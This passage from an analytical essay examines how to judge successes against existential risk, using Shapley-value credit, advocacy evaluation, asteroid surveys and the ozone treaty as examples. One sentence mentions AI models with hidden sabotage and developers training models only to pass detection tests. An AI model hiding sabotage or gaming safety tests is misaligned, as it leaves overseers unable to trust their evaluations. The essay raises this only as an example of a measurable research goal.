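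*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment that tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could be checked. In it, 1,284 people recruited online did ten forecasting tasks. Those under reciprocal scoring were slightly less accurate than those rewarded for being right, but the difference was not statistically significant, and both groups beat a control group. According to the review, though, the set-up was closer to a related method, which scores people against a stand-in for the truth. A second study used reciprocal scoring on something nobody can observe, so it could only show how the method would run in practice.

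A particular weakness of using the method for existential risk is that forecasters who have all read the same famous estimate can score well by repeating it.

Some people have also judged who is more credible by how well they predict others' views. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the fifth of superforecasters in the 2022 tournament who best predicted other people's answers with the fifth who did worst. The best predictors put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst put it at 7%. For experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the people with the lower estimates understood their opponents' arguments better. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose own view is close to the typical one will predict others' answers well even without understanding them.

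The Forecasting Research Institute has since tried to find earlier events that would lead both sides to change their estimates of the risk. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, it brought together 11 people sceptical about the danger from AI and 11 concerned about it, and studied why they disagreed. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers would be informative about the risk.

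People who disagree about existential risk could make some successes more legible by agreeing in advance on what evidence would lower their estimates. For example, a sceptic and a worrier might agree that they would both lower theirs if independent testers could reliably find sabotage hidden in AI models by 2030. Both would then recognise a project that made this possible as a success. They would still need to watch for developers who train their models only to pass the test.

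### Near misses and smaller disasters

Near misses are far more common than extinctions, so researchers can count them. Suppose the world's laboratories have 40 escapes of dangerous germs in one decade, adopt stricter rules, and have 20 in the next. If the escapes are independent, a count of 20 is about 460 times as likely under a halved rate as under an unchanged one. By comparison, fifty years of survival gave a ratio of 1.05 for a risk that had also halved.

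The accident count may still mislead. Laboratories that now face fines might stop reporting accidents. The rules might also prevent careless handling of ordinary germs but do nothing about the one laboratory that engineers lethal ones. Even a well-documented near miss can be hard to interpret. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. People may take this as proof that the system nearly failed or that its human safeguard worked.

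The number of smaller disasters is also an imperfect guide to existential risk. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030. If none happened, health officials would have some reason to think they had got better at containing ordinary outbreaks. They would learn less about engineered pandemics, because somebody designing a weapon can choose properties that natural diseases rarely combine. A bad outbreak can also make the world safer by frightening governments into preparing, so more small disasters don't always mean more existential risk.

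### Did preparedness scores predict COVID-19?

Another substitute is to score how well prepared countries are and treat a higher score as a sign of lower risk. The Global Health Security Index, first published in 2019, rated 195 countries on their readiness for biological threats. COVID-19 emerged within months, giving researchers a rare chance to test a proxy against a real global catastrophe. In 2020, Boyd, Wilson and Nelson argued that the index would be useful only if someone could show that its scores matched real outcomes.

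The GHS Index at first seemed to have predicted covid-19 outcomes poorly. The United States had the highest score of any country, then suffered a very large number of deaths. *Explaining covid-19 performance* found that the index had correctly rated the world in general as unprepared but had not predicted how individual countries would do. It attributed this partly to the index overlooking political and social conditions and the role of civil society. The GHS Index team also compared the 2019 scores with excess deaths (deaths beyond the number expected in normal years) over the first 500 days. Outcomes were linked to factors the index had left out, such as social cohesion.

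Later analyses were more favourable to the Global Health Security Index. Raw comparisons make countries with low scores look more successful than they were, because these countries are often poor, with young populations that COVID-19 was less likely to kill and death registers that miss many victims. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality* adjusted for age and under-reporting and found that higher scores went with fewer excess deaths. A briefing from PHCC, a public health centre in New Zealand, analysed islands separately. Higher scores strongly predicted lower excess mortality elsewhere but had no meaningful relationship with deaths among the islands, probably because some islands kept the virus out, which the index did not measure well.

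So the index does seem to contain some information about how countries fare. But researchers established this only by making adjustments after they had seen the death figures. Nobody knew in 2019 which adjustments would matter, and nobody knows which will matter in the next pandemic. Comparing countries also can't show that raising one country's score would save lives there, because being well run may lead a country both to score well and to cope well. The index's makers concede in *Africa Making Progress on Health Security; Sustained Actions & Investment Are Essential* that it cannot predict how well countries will use their capacities in a crisis.

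COVID-19 was also far milder than the pandemics that people fear could cause extinction. A country's hospitals and laboratories might matter a great deal when most of their staff come to work, but hardly at all when the staff are too frightened to leave home.

### Measured, estimated or arbitrary?

In the 2023 forum argument about longtermism, the sceptic pressed the defender to say how likely an engineered pandemic was to end civilisation, and on what basis. The defender agreed that people can estimate this chance by weighing the arguments, but declined to give a figure because it would be somewhat arbitrary.

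Someone who calls the risk "non-negligible" and spends money on it that could have bought bed nets is acting as if it were above some threshold, even if they refuse to give a number. If they state the number, other people can at least criticise it. There is also some evidence that forecasting is a real skill, since the tournament's participants clearly beat the public on short-range questions, and the median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's.

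The main argument for calling the estimates "arbitrary" is that they change easily with how the question is asked. When the tournament's researchers asked members of the public for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, but acknowledged that there is very little research on forecasting low probabilities. Experts can be inconsistent too. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a 2023 survey in which AI experts expected machines to match humans at all tasks by 2047 but not to automate all human labour until 2116.

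Such errors are hard to correct from a track record. To check whether events that a forecaster rates at 1 in 10,000 happen about that often, someone would have to collect tens of thousands of similar predictions and wait for the results.

Calling every estimate arbitrary therefore seems too strong, but a claim to have removed exactly two basis points is much more precise than the evidence allows. In the pathogen example, that claim combines a failure rate that somebody might have measured with two guesses. If a charity publishes all three figures, a sceptic can keep the failure rate and replace the guesses with their own.

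## How much credit does any one person or group deserve?

Whether a result lowered existential risk and who caused that result are separate questions, and evidence about one does little to answer the other. A charity that publishes every figure behind its claimed reduction in risk still has to show that it caused the reduction. Campaigners may be able to prove that they wrote every clause of a law that turns out to be useless. A treaty may make everyone safer even though so many governments and campaign groups worked on it that nobody can tell whose work mattered. Donors need to know who caused a result because they have to decide whom to fund next, but someone who only wants to know whether humanity is safer can ignore the question.

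### When everybody is replaceable

People in effective altruism usually measure credit by counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given person or group. This works well for one person acting alone, but Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that it fails when several parties act together, because their separate credits can add up to more or less than the good they did.

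Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each, and a $2,000 project would produce 15 units of good. If both give, the project goes ahead, but it would have failed if either had not given. Each can therefore claim credit for all 15 units, so together they claim 30. This double counting can also lead them to choose worse projects. Suppose each could instead fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10 units, for a total of 20. A donor who looks only at their own counterfactual impact will still prefer the joint project, because 15 is more than 10.

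Measuring credit by counterfactual impact can also produce the opposite error. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus at roughly the same time, so if either had never lived, the world would still have had it from the other. Each has a counterfactual impact of zero, so by this measure neither gets any credit.

The same thing can happen with a warning about a dangerous technology, such as scientists' warning about mirror bacteria (microbes built from mirror-image molecules, which nobody has yet made). Suppose a researcher needs money from only one of two funders to produce a warning, and both pay. If either funder had withheld its money, the other's would have been enough. Each funder therefore has zero counterfactual impact, although the researcher could have done nothing without funding. If both funders accept this analysis and withdraw, there is no warning.

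The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, avoids this result. It imagines the parties joining one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each one adds on joining. In this example, all the credit in each order goes to whoever makes the warning possible:

| Order of joining | Who makes the warning possible |
|---|---|
| Researcher, Funder A, Funder B | Funder A |
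| Researcher, Funder B, Funder A | Funder B |
| Funder A, Researcher, Funder B | Researcher |
| Funder B, Researcher, Funder A | Researcher |
| Funder A, Funder B, Researcher | Researcher |
| Funder B, Funder A, Researcher | Researcher |

The Shapley value is each party's average contribution over the six orders. The researcher makes the difference in four of them and gets 2/3 of the credit, while each funder makes the difference in one and gets 1/6. If the warning removed 3 basis points of existential risk, the researcher can claim 2 basis points and each funder half a basis point.

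The Shapley value's shares always add up to the whole effect, parties who contribute equally get equal shares, and anyone who makes no difference, whatever order the parties join in, gets nothing. Splitting the credit equally three ways would meet the first two conditions but not the third. Mathematicians have shown that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets all three and also lets people add up their credit from separate projects.

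The method divides blame in the same way. In one of Sempere's examples, ten people each copy GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and release it to the public. The first release does all the damage, which he sets at 10 million units. Each person has zero counterfactual impact, because the other nine would have done it anyway, but each has a Shapley value of minus 1 million. By this method, longtermists who supported DeepMind and OpenAI early could bear a share of the blame for any resulting harm, even if less careful people would otherwise have founded similar companies.

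### Objections to Shapley values

Several people who replied to Sempere thought that Shapley values could mislead someone who still has a decision to make. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 into the joint project. Alice can complete it and produce 15 units, or fund her own project and produce 10. Her Shapley share of the joint project is 7.5 units, so if she follows it, she will choose her own project and waste Bob's money.

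Defenders answered that Bob no longer has a choice, so his payment should be treated as fixed. Alice is then the only party, so her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact, 15. This works, but someone has to judge which parties can still change their minds. A large foundation that funds the same field every year is rarely in Alice's position, because other funders watch what it does and adjust their own plans.

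An EA Forum discussion of COVID-19 vaccines includes a case in which counterfactual impact and Shapley value both lead to bad decisions. Suppose a vaccine is worth $8 billion, and each of three teams can spend $2 billion on an independent 50% chance of making one. The expected value after costs is $2 billion with either one or two teams, but $1 billion with three. A team that expects the other two to go ahead adds a 12.5% chance of success, worth $1 billion, which is less than its $2 billion cost, so it should stay out. If all three reason this way, nobody makes a vaccine. If all three take part, each has a Shapley value of about $2.3 billion, which is more than its cost. Teams that decide by Shapley value will therefore all join, and the world pays for one team too many. The teams would do better to talk and agree on who drops out.

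Shapley values also require information that evaluators rarely have. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) describes two farmers who move a rock that neither could lift alone. They share the credit equally because everyone knows it takes exactly two. Campaigns against harmful customs lack this certainty. Foot-binding in China lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up, but nobody could have known in advance how large that minority had to be. Without knowing what each smaller group would have achieved, an evaluator cannot fill in the table of orders.

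The warning example has the same weakness, because it assumes that the researcher would have produced nothing without funding. Nobody can observe the probability that the researcher would have published the warning unpaid, but if it was 40%, each funder's share falls from 1/6 to 1/10.

The answer also depends on how people count the parties. If the two funders merge, the researcher's share falls from 2/3 to 1/2 for the same work. Sempere gives a hypothetical case in which a small charity spends $100,000 on reminders that bring 500,000 more people to a government's vaccination clinics. The charity pays $0.40 for each vaccination it can claim if the government counts as one party, but $2.20 if the government counts as ten agencies that are all necessary.

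Finally, Shapley values don't depend on the order in which people join, so they can reward bad judgement. A funder who pays for a hopeless project gets half the credit if an unexpected partner rescues it.

Shapley values are most useful for dividing credit among people who have already acted, when the evaluator knows roughly what each could have done without the others. Someone deciding what to do next should instead predict how the others will respond.

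### Getting the same law sooner

Advocates who clearly got a law passed may only have made it pass sooner. Suppose existential risk is 0.1% a year, or 10 basis points, and a new law cuts it by a tenth, or 1 basis point a year. If the same law would have passed two years later without the advocates, they deserve credit for a reduction of 2 basis points. From the third year on, the annual risk is the same as it would have been without them. If the law stays in force for fifty years and they claim its whole effect, they claim about 50 basis points, which is 25 times the reduction they caused.

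Nobody knows exactly how long the delay would have been. An evaluator might think there was a 50% chance that the law would have come two years later, a 30% chance that it would have come ten years later, and a 20% chance that it would not have come within the fifty years. The average delay is then 14 years, so the advocates can expect credit for about 14 basis points. But 10 of those 14 come from the 20% chance of no law within the fifty years. A sceptic who puts that chance at 2%, and moves the rest to the two-year delay, brings the total down to about 5.4 basis points.

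Analysts of policy campaigns often count a win as about five extra years of the policy. One EA Forum user argued that the true figure is more than ten times as high. Another replied that analysts may choose a short period deliberately, to account for policies that remain in force but stop mattering. In the example, the estimate is 5 basis points with the shorter period and 50 with the longer one.

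Speeding up a law can also do harm. Suppose the early law is a compromise, and without it parliament would have passed a stronger law two years later, cutting the risk by a fifth. Compared with waiting for the stronger law, the early law lowers the risk by a total of 2 basis points over the first two years, then raises it by 1 basis point every year after that. The net benefit is zero after four years and negative from then on. This is a realistic danger because a modest reform often lets politicians feel that they have dealt with a problem, and it can exhaust the campaigners.

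### How evaluators trace influence

Evaluators can't rerun history without the advocates, so they look for traces of influence. In process tracing, an evaluator asks what evidence should exist if the advocates caused a decision and how likely the same evidence would be if they hadn't. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a campaign group's briefing led a ministry to add a safety clause, then finds that the clause repeats an odd numerical error from the briefing. If the chance of finding such a trace was 25% if the briefing mattered and 1% if it didn't, the evaluator should now be about 86% sure that it mattered. If the ministry's files instead contain the finished clause from a month before anyone had seen the briefing, then the briefing didn't lead the ministry to add it.

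Even the copied error doesn't prove that the group made a lasting difference, because the official might have used another group's briefing if this one had never arrived. Process tracing is good at showing who helped cause a decision, but much weaker at showing whether somebody else would have taken their place.

Contribution analysis is less ambitious. The evaluator lists the steps by which the campaign was supposed to work, gathers evidence for each, and then looks for rival explanations, such as a laboratory accident in the news or a new minister who already supported the law. If the evidence supports the steps and the rival explanations account for only part of the result, the evaluator concludes that the campaign contributed. This avoids false precision, but it gives donors no percentages for comparing campaigns.

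The political scientists Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt doubted that any general method would do much better. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they compared two American campaigns, one for health care reform and one for a law to limit carbon emissions. Both ran for more than a decade, were well funded and had built broad coalitions. Congress passed the health law in 2010, but the carbon bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might have been mainly luck, so an evaluator who credited the winners' tactics could easily be wrong. They also said that no single organisation is ever responsible for a successful campaign, even if many claim to be.

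Teles and Schmitt concluded that evaluating advocacy takes trained judgement, like that of an intelligence analyst weighing unreliable informants against one another. They advised funders to make many different bets and judge the whole portfolio over a long period, including whether the reforms last. US airline deregulation lasted, but the Tax Reform Act of 1986 was gradually undone. Most radically, they suggested evaluating advocates instead of particular campaigns, by asking how well an organisation adapts and whom policymakers listen to.

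More than a decade later, the two discussed the article in *A shield not a sword*, an interview by Firetail, a consultancy that evaluates advocacy. Teles compared political change to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, where someone spins the cylinder every day. He said advocates need to have a bullet ready, but mostly chance decides whether its chamber comes up. He thought people almost always read too much into political victories.

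Their approach may well lead funders to better decisions, but it makes success less legible, because an outsider can't check a judgement that rests on an evaluator's private network and feel for politics.

The Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* describes a framework that complements expert judgement by scoring a campaign on nine conditions, including effective champions and favourable timing. A sceptic can at least see which condition they disagree about. But the framework helps funders choose between campaigns, and a campaign that met all nine conditions may still have made no difference to the result.

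A similar gap appears in the work of lawyers who campaign on existential risk. For *Existential Advocacy* (Bliss, 2024), Bliss, a law professor, conducted 53 interviews and studied one organisation, the Legal Priorities Project, from the inside. One interviewee said that lawmakers asked how they could think about extinction with so many "crocodiles closer to the boat". Bliss treats efficacy as the question of how to affect such a large, uncertain and abstract problem. The advocates choose goals and strategies through formal processes meant to maximise impact and limit cognitive biases, an approach he calls the "priorities methodology". He considers this an innovation in legal campaigning, though it creates tensions when the advocates try to mobilise a broader movement.

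Choosing carefully in advance is a good reason to expect results, but it isn't evidence of results. Bliss also writes that the movement has already helped to establish new legal mechanisms on AI safety, existential risk and the rights of future generations. "Helped" doesn't specify how much of the credit the movement deserves, or whether the mechanisms reduced the risk.

### Who can vouch for a claim?

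Advocates usually know most about what they did, and they also have the strongest reasons to exaggerate it. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, therefore looks for independent referees and written sources that might confirm or contradict an organisation's own account. It ranks testimony in this order, from most to least useful:

1. well-informed people with a reason to play down the organisation's role, such as a rival;
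2. well-informed people with no reason to mislead, such as officials who worked on the policy;
3. well-informed people who do have a reason to mislead, such as the organisation's campaign partners;
4. people who know less about what happened.

A rival's admission that a law would have failed without the group is strong evidence. But sources can't be ranked mechanically, because a defeated lobbyist may exaggerate the other side's power to excuse the loss, and officials may flatter advocates they expect to meet again. Founders Pledge's *Our approach to charity* puts the research time at around 20 days for each organisation it eventually recommends. That time also has to cover the organisation's team, future projects and cost-effectiveness, among other things, so the check on any one claimed victory may be fairly brief.

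Asking the decision-makers is often the easiest way to check who deserves credit. One EA Forum user who works in communications asked people in Washington what had set off political interest in AI safety, and they overwhelmingly named a 2023 open letter about the risk of extinction. This is useful evidence of the letter's influence, but people tend to remember public events, and they probably wouldn't mention an adviser who had quietly persuaded a senator the month before.

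Annual lists of achievements can easily inflate credit. *EA Wins 2023* (2023) celebrated results "from in and around" effective altruism, including new government action on AI and the cancellation of an American programme to hunt for dangerous viruses. It also said the World Health Organization had quickly prequalified a new malaria vaccine, a step towards distributing it, after advocacy from many people, including a member of the campaign group 1Day Sooner. A commenter asked which of the listed events would have happened anyway, and how much later.

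Josh Morrison, who runs 1Day Sooner, made a more cautious claim about the vaccine than the one in the list. His group had pressed for a faster decision and asked journalists to inquire about it. They expected to wait until at least January, but the announcement came a few days before Christmas. He wrote that he didn't know whether it had happened sooner because of them. The group could document its campaign and the decision, but couldn't show that the campaign had caused the decision.

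Lists like this also leave out most failures. If twenty groups each run a campaign with a 1 in 20 chance of appearing to succeed by luck, on average one of them will appear to succeed. Readers who hear only about that one will overestimate how well such campaigns work.

When several funders support the same group, each can report the same success. If three foundations each pay a third of the cost of a project that removes 6 basis points, and each reports the full 6, adding up their reports gives 18. The EA Forum's explainer on *Shapley values* attributes this kind of double counting to funders not considering what would happen if the others did not cooperate. Charities that advise donors have a related problem with "money moved", the total given through them or on their advice. Some of those donors would have given the same amount to an equally effective charity anyway, so Rethink Priorities,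 a research organisation, announced a seminar for August 2026 on a more standardised measure.

Funders who attract other funders can also claim too much credit. In Sempere's example, the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets, which prompts the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent half as well. The Against Malaria Foundation's counterfactual impact is equivalent to $1.2 million of nets and the Gates Foundation's is $400,000, so together they would get $1.6 million of credit for $1.4 million of nets. Their Shapley values are $1.1 million and $300,000, which add up to $1.4 million.

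Credit for confidential influence is harder to assign. Some of the most valuable work may be done in private, such as when an adviser talks a minister out of a dangerous policy, and the adviser would lose the minister's trust by publicising it. Outsiders then can't distinguish an adviser with a secret success from one with none. Rivals, who make the best referees, are the people least likely to have witnessed the conversation.

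An adviser could show dated notes and messages to an independent reviewer who promises to keep them private. The success would then be legible to the reviewer, but outsiders would have to trust the reviewer's judgment. Even insiders may not know how much credit they deserve. Morrison was fairly confident that his earlier campaign on reimbursing kidney donors had changed government policy, because he had seen some of the text before its release. But he acknowledged that decision-makers often have a reason to flatter advocates, and that someone inside the process may still not know whether it would have gone ahead without them.

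## Which global risks were reduced before longtermism had a name?

Governments and scientists were working on global threats long before anyone called the work longtermist. The 2023 forum question excluded their results, but they have longer records than any longtermist work. The search for large asteroids has the most complete record.

A near-Earth asteroid is one whose orbit brings it within 1.3 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. In 1991 NASA sponsored an international workshop on how to find them. Its report, *The Spaceguard Survey*, concluded that the greatest danger came from bodies more than 1 km across, and that people would usually have at least several decades to respond after finding one on course for the Earth. An impact of that size could disrupt the climate worldwide and kill billions of people. *Surveys, Astrometric Follow-up & Population Statistics* (Jedicke, Granvik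 and colleagues, 2015) reports that scientists thought the thousand or so bodies of this size carried about 90% of the total risk from impacts.

Funding for asteroid searches came slowly. Morrison (2000), in *NEO News*, recalled that Congress asked for a ten-year survey in July 1994, the week a comet struck Jupiter. NASA set up a committee to plan one, then effectively rejected its recommendations in 1995. Several television documentaries and a false alarm about an asteroid followed in early 1998. That May, NASA's Carl Pilcher told Congress that the agency would find 90% of near-Earth asteroids over 1 km within ten years, and NASA raised the search budget to about $3.5 million a year.

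Digital cameras were getting cheaper, and the Air Force had already developed fast ones for tracking satellites. LINEAR, a survey in New Mexico that used this technology, found more than a third of all the large asteroids. Even so, in 2000 the astronomer Alan Harris calculated that the searchers were working at no more than half the necessary speed and would not finish until about 2015. According to *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (Grav, Mainzer and colleagues, 2023), they reached the 90% mark around 2010, two years late but about five years earlier than Harris had calculated. If the budget had stayed at $3.5 million a year, the whole search would have cost NASA about $42 million.

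To know that they have found 90% of the asteroids above a given size, astronomers need to estimate how many they haven't found. They do this by checking how many of the asteroids they pick up on a given night are already in the catalogue. If nearly all of them are, few remain. The estimates still vary. Morrison's *NEO News (07/01/08) Population and impact frequency* (2008) reprints an article in which Harris put the survey at 79% complete, while an official at NASA headquarters got 86% using almost the same discoveries but a smaller estimate of the total. But new finds of large asteroids fell from 19 in 2011 to 4 in 2022 while yearly discoveries of all sizes more than tripled, as one would expect if few large ones were left. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 known asteroids over 1 km, with about 50 left to find. Astronomers have found 11,373 over 140 metres,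 and about 14,000 remain.

### How much risk was there?

Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, simulated 5 million near-Earth objects over 140 metres for 150 years. Three hit the Earth, or about 4 in a billion per object per year. At this rate, the 924 large asteroids that NASA thinks exist would have about a 0.037% chance of producing an impact in a century if none of their orbits were known. The 50 still undiscovered have about a 0.002% chance, which is 0.035 percentage points lower.

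The rate is based on only three simulated impacts. One more or one fewer would change the first figure to 0.049% or 0.025%, and an older estimate of the rate would give 0.016%. The rate is also an average over very different orbits. About 45% of the known large asteroids stay outside the Earth's orbit, so they add to the count but are very unlikely to hit us soon, while others regularly cross our path. The missing 50 are hard to find because of their orbits, so they may be more or less dangerous than average.

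A more serious limit is that a 1 km asteroid probably wouldn't cause human extinction. The table gives rough chances of impact for asteroids of different sizes, assuming nobody had looked for them. The first two rows use the rate from Nugent and colleagues. The third uses Morrison's estimate in *NEO News (01/15/04) Risk Reduction* (2004) that an impact threatens civilisation about once every 2 million years. The fourth uses Harris's estimate that an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once every 100 million years.

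| Size of asteroid | Chance of an impact per century | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| Over 140 m | 0.9% | Devastation of a region |
| Over 1 km | 0.037% | Disrupted climate, perhaps billions of deaths |
| Over 2 km | 0.005% | Possible collapse of civilisation |
| About 10 km | 0.0001% | Mass extinction |

Harris thought the three known near-Earth asteroids of about 10 km were almost certainly the only ones. So astronomers have ruled out the impacts most likely to cause extinction, but the chance of one this century was only about a hundredth of a basis point to begin with. Most of the 3.5 basis points was a risk of global catastrophe. Some of that risk was also existential if a 2 km asteroid could cause a collapse from which humanity never recovers, but Morrison admitted that researchers know rather little about what would make civilisation collapse.

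The catalogue also can't rule out impacts by comets arriving from the outer solar system for the first time in thousands of years. These comets are only a small part of the danger, but they can appear with little warning.

### Did the survey make anyone safer?

None of the large asteroids that astronomers have found will hit Earth in the next century or so. That was already true before anyone found them, so it is odd to say that finding them reduced the risk.

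In 2004, astronomers disagreed about whether finding asteroids reduces the risk of an impact. David Tholen of the University of Hawaii said that the risk was the same as it had been five years earlier, that only our knowledge of it had changed, and that someone would have to move an asteroid to change the risk itself. As an example, he said that scientists in 1990 thought there were 2,000 large near-Earth asteroids and later revised the number to about 1,000, which halved the estimated danger without making anyone safer. Harris replied that the risk is the chance per object multiplied by the number of undiscovered objects, so it falls with every asteroid that astronomers find and rule out as a threat. The journalist Oliver Morton thought that the survey had made people safer, but that its purpose was to tell us how safe we are.

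I think it helps to separate what the survey found from what it could have found.

On the figures above, about 370 of a million copies of the Earth in 1998 would have a large asteroid on course to hit within a century. Without a survey, all 370 would be hit. A survey that finds 95% of large asteroids would warn about 350 of them, and if half of those managed to deflect the asteroid, 175 would escape. The 999,630 Earths with no such asteroid would only learn that they were never in danger, and ours is almost certainly one of them. The survey was worth paying for in 1998 because it gave an Earth in danger a chance to escape, even though ours turned out to have nothing to deflect. But it lowered the actual chance of an impact only to the extent that somebody could have acted on the warning. If nobody could deflect asteroids, 370 Earths would still be hit, although people who knew the date could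 at least store food and leave the area.

When NASA announced its asteroid results in 2011, Tim Spahr, who ran the world's clearing house for asteroid observations, said that astronomers had substantially reduced the risk of a really large asteroid hitting "before we could find and warn of it" (The Register, 2011). That is a narrower claim than saying they had reduced the risk of an impact.

The claim is weaker still once we consider what would have happened without the NASA search. The National Academies' *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies* described the United States as the only country with an active, government-sponsored search, so no other government was about to do it. But astronomers were going to build large survey telescopes for other reasons, and those would eventually have found most of the big asteroids. If that had taken another twenty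 years, the NASA search mattered mainly if an impact was due within those twenty years or soon after, when a later warning would have come too late.

### Deflecting an asteroid

NASA made the first attempt to move an asteroid on 26 September 2022, when it crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 150 metres across that orbits a larger one called Didymos. The spacecraft hit at more than 22,000 km/h (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater*, 2026). Dimorphos had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes to orbit Didymos, and the crash shortened this by 33 minutes. Astronomers anywhere could time the new orbit with a telescope, which makes this one of the most legible results in the field.

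According to Lea (2026), in *Hera probe gets 1st good look at asteroid system*, the crash changed the asteroid's speed by about 2.7 millimetres per second. If a spacecraft changed the speed of an asteroid orbiting the Sun by the same amount, each orbit would take slightly more or less time, and the asteroid would drift from where it would otherwise have been by very roughly 250 km a year. At that rate, it would take about 25 years to drift by the Earth's radius. The survey and the deflection therefore depend on each other, since a spacecraft is little use without decades of warning.

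DART is much weaker evidence about the asteroids that matter for existential risk. A 1 km asteroid with the same density as Dimorphos would be about 300 times as heavy, so the same spacecraft would change its speed by about a hundredth of a millimetre per second. Deflecting it would take hundreds of such spacecraft, a far heavier one, or a nuclear explosive, which nobody has tested on an asteroid.

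Engineers also can't yet predict the size of the push very well, because it depends on how much rock flies off the asteroid. The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft reached Dimorphos in late 2026 to find out more. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) reports that the crater spans the asteroid's entire width, that Dimorphos is tumbling, and that hundreds of boulders are orbiting the pair. Hera still has to measure the asteroid's mass so that scientists can calculate how much momentum the crash transferred.

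Exame's *15 mil asteroides que podem destruir cidades não são monitorados, diz Nasa* (2026) reports that Nancy Chabot, who led the DART mission, said in February 2026 that no deflection spacecraft was on standby. Unlike the survey, such a spacecraft would also raise the worry, mentioned earlier, that someone could use the same technology to aim an asteroid at the Earth.

### The 2024 YR4 alarm

The warning system had a real test in early 2025. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination* (Borzych, 2025) describes how a telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Three teams in the United States and Italy separately calculated that it had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. The estimate started at about 0.05%, passed 1% in late January and peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. Two days later it was below 1%, and further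 observations soon reduced it almost to zero.

An alarming rise like this often comes before a near miss. Early observations leave a long stretch of space where the asteroid might be in 2032, and the Earth takes up a tiny part of it. As astronomers narrow that stretch, the Earth takes up a growing share of it, until new observations show that the asteroid will be somewhere else and the estimated chance of impact drops sharply.

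At least 63 observatories and other instruments published over 500 observations of the asteroid 2024 YR4, and the James Webb Space Telescope helped to show that it was about 60 metres across, large enough to wreck a city but far too small to cause extinction. Borzych thinks that in earlier decades astronomers would have missed such an object or lost track of it. The episode shows that they can now spot a possible impact years ahead, warn governments and work out within weeks whether it will happen. It also exposed a gap in detection. Astronomers found 2024 YR4 two days after its closest approach to the Earth, so if it had been on course to hit on that pass, nobody would have known beforehand. Ground telescopes have trouble seeing anything that comes from the direction of the Sun, which is why an asteroid about 18 metres across reached the Russian city of Chelyabinsk unseen in 2013 and injured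 more than 1,500 people.

The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (June 2025) found that only one full-time civil servant was overseeing NASA's planetary defence office, with help from one contractor. Congress had told NASA to find 90% of the asteroids over 140 metres by 2020, but by April 2025 it had found about 45%. NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that should find most of the rest, had slipped from 2026 to 2028, and its estimated cost had risen from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, because NASA had not funded it steadily. Two internal reviews had pointed out the office's problems, but officials told the auditors that neither had led to changes in funding or staffing.

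Radar for tracking asteroids is also in short supply. It can measure an asteroid's position far more precisely than a telescope can, and in 2021 it helped rule out the last possible impacts by Apophis, an asteroid over 300 metres wide. But the Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico stopped working in 2020, and *Newsletter November 2026* (2026), from ESA's NEO Coordination Centre, lists the main dish at Goldstone, California, as under maintenance.

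These failings matter much more for cities and regions than for humanity's survival. Harris estimated in 2008 that the asteroids still undiscovered would kill an average of about 80 people a year, and asked how much further that number needed to fall when each reduction costs more than the last. The asteroid programme is therefore a legible success against a global catastrophe, but only a much smaller part of that success concerns existential risk. The programme meets most of the six criteria well and is weakest on how much it blocked a path to existential harm.

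### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol dealt with a danger that was certain to come. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. These gases drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which blocks most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described the process in 1974, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the protocol in 1987. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the substances it controls.

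Scientists can check the result by sampling the air. In 2018 an American team noticed that one of the banned gases, CFC-11, was declining more slowly than expected. Other researchers traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. Few treaties have such a good independent check on whether countries obey them. The ozone layer recovers slowly because CFCs last for decades, but in 2022 a United Nations-backed panel expected it to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

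To estimate the harm avoided, Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065, that world had lost about two-thirds of its ozone, and fair-skinned people in cities like Washington would have sunburned in about five minutes in summer. The simulation assumes that nobody would have reacted, which is doubtful. As skin cancers multiplied and crops suffered, governments would very probably have banned CFCs some years or decades later, so the Montreal Protocol deserves credit for preventing the damage that this delay would have caused.

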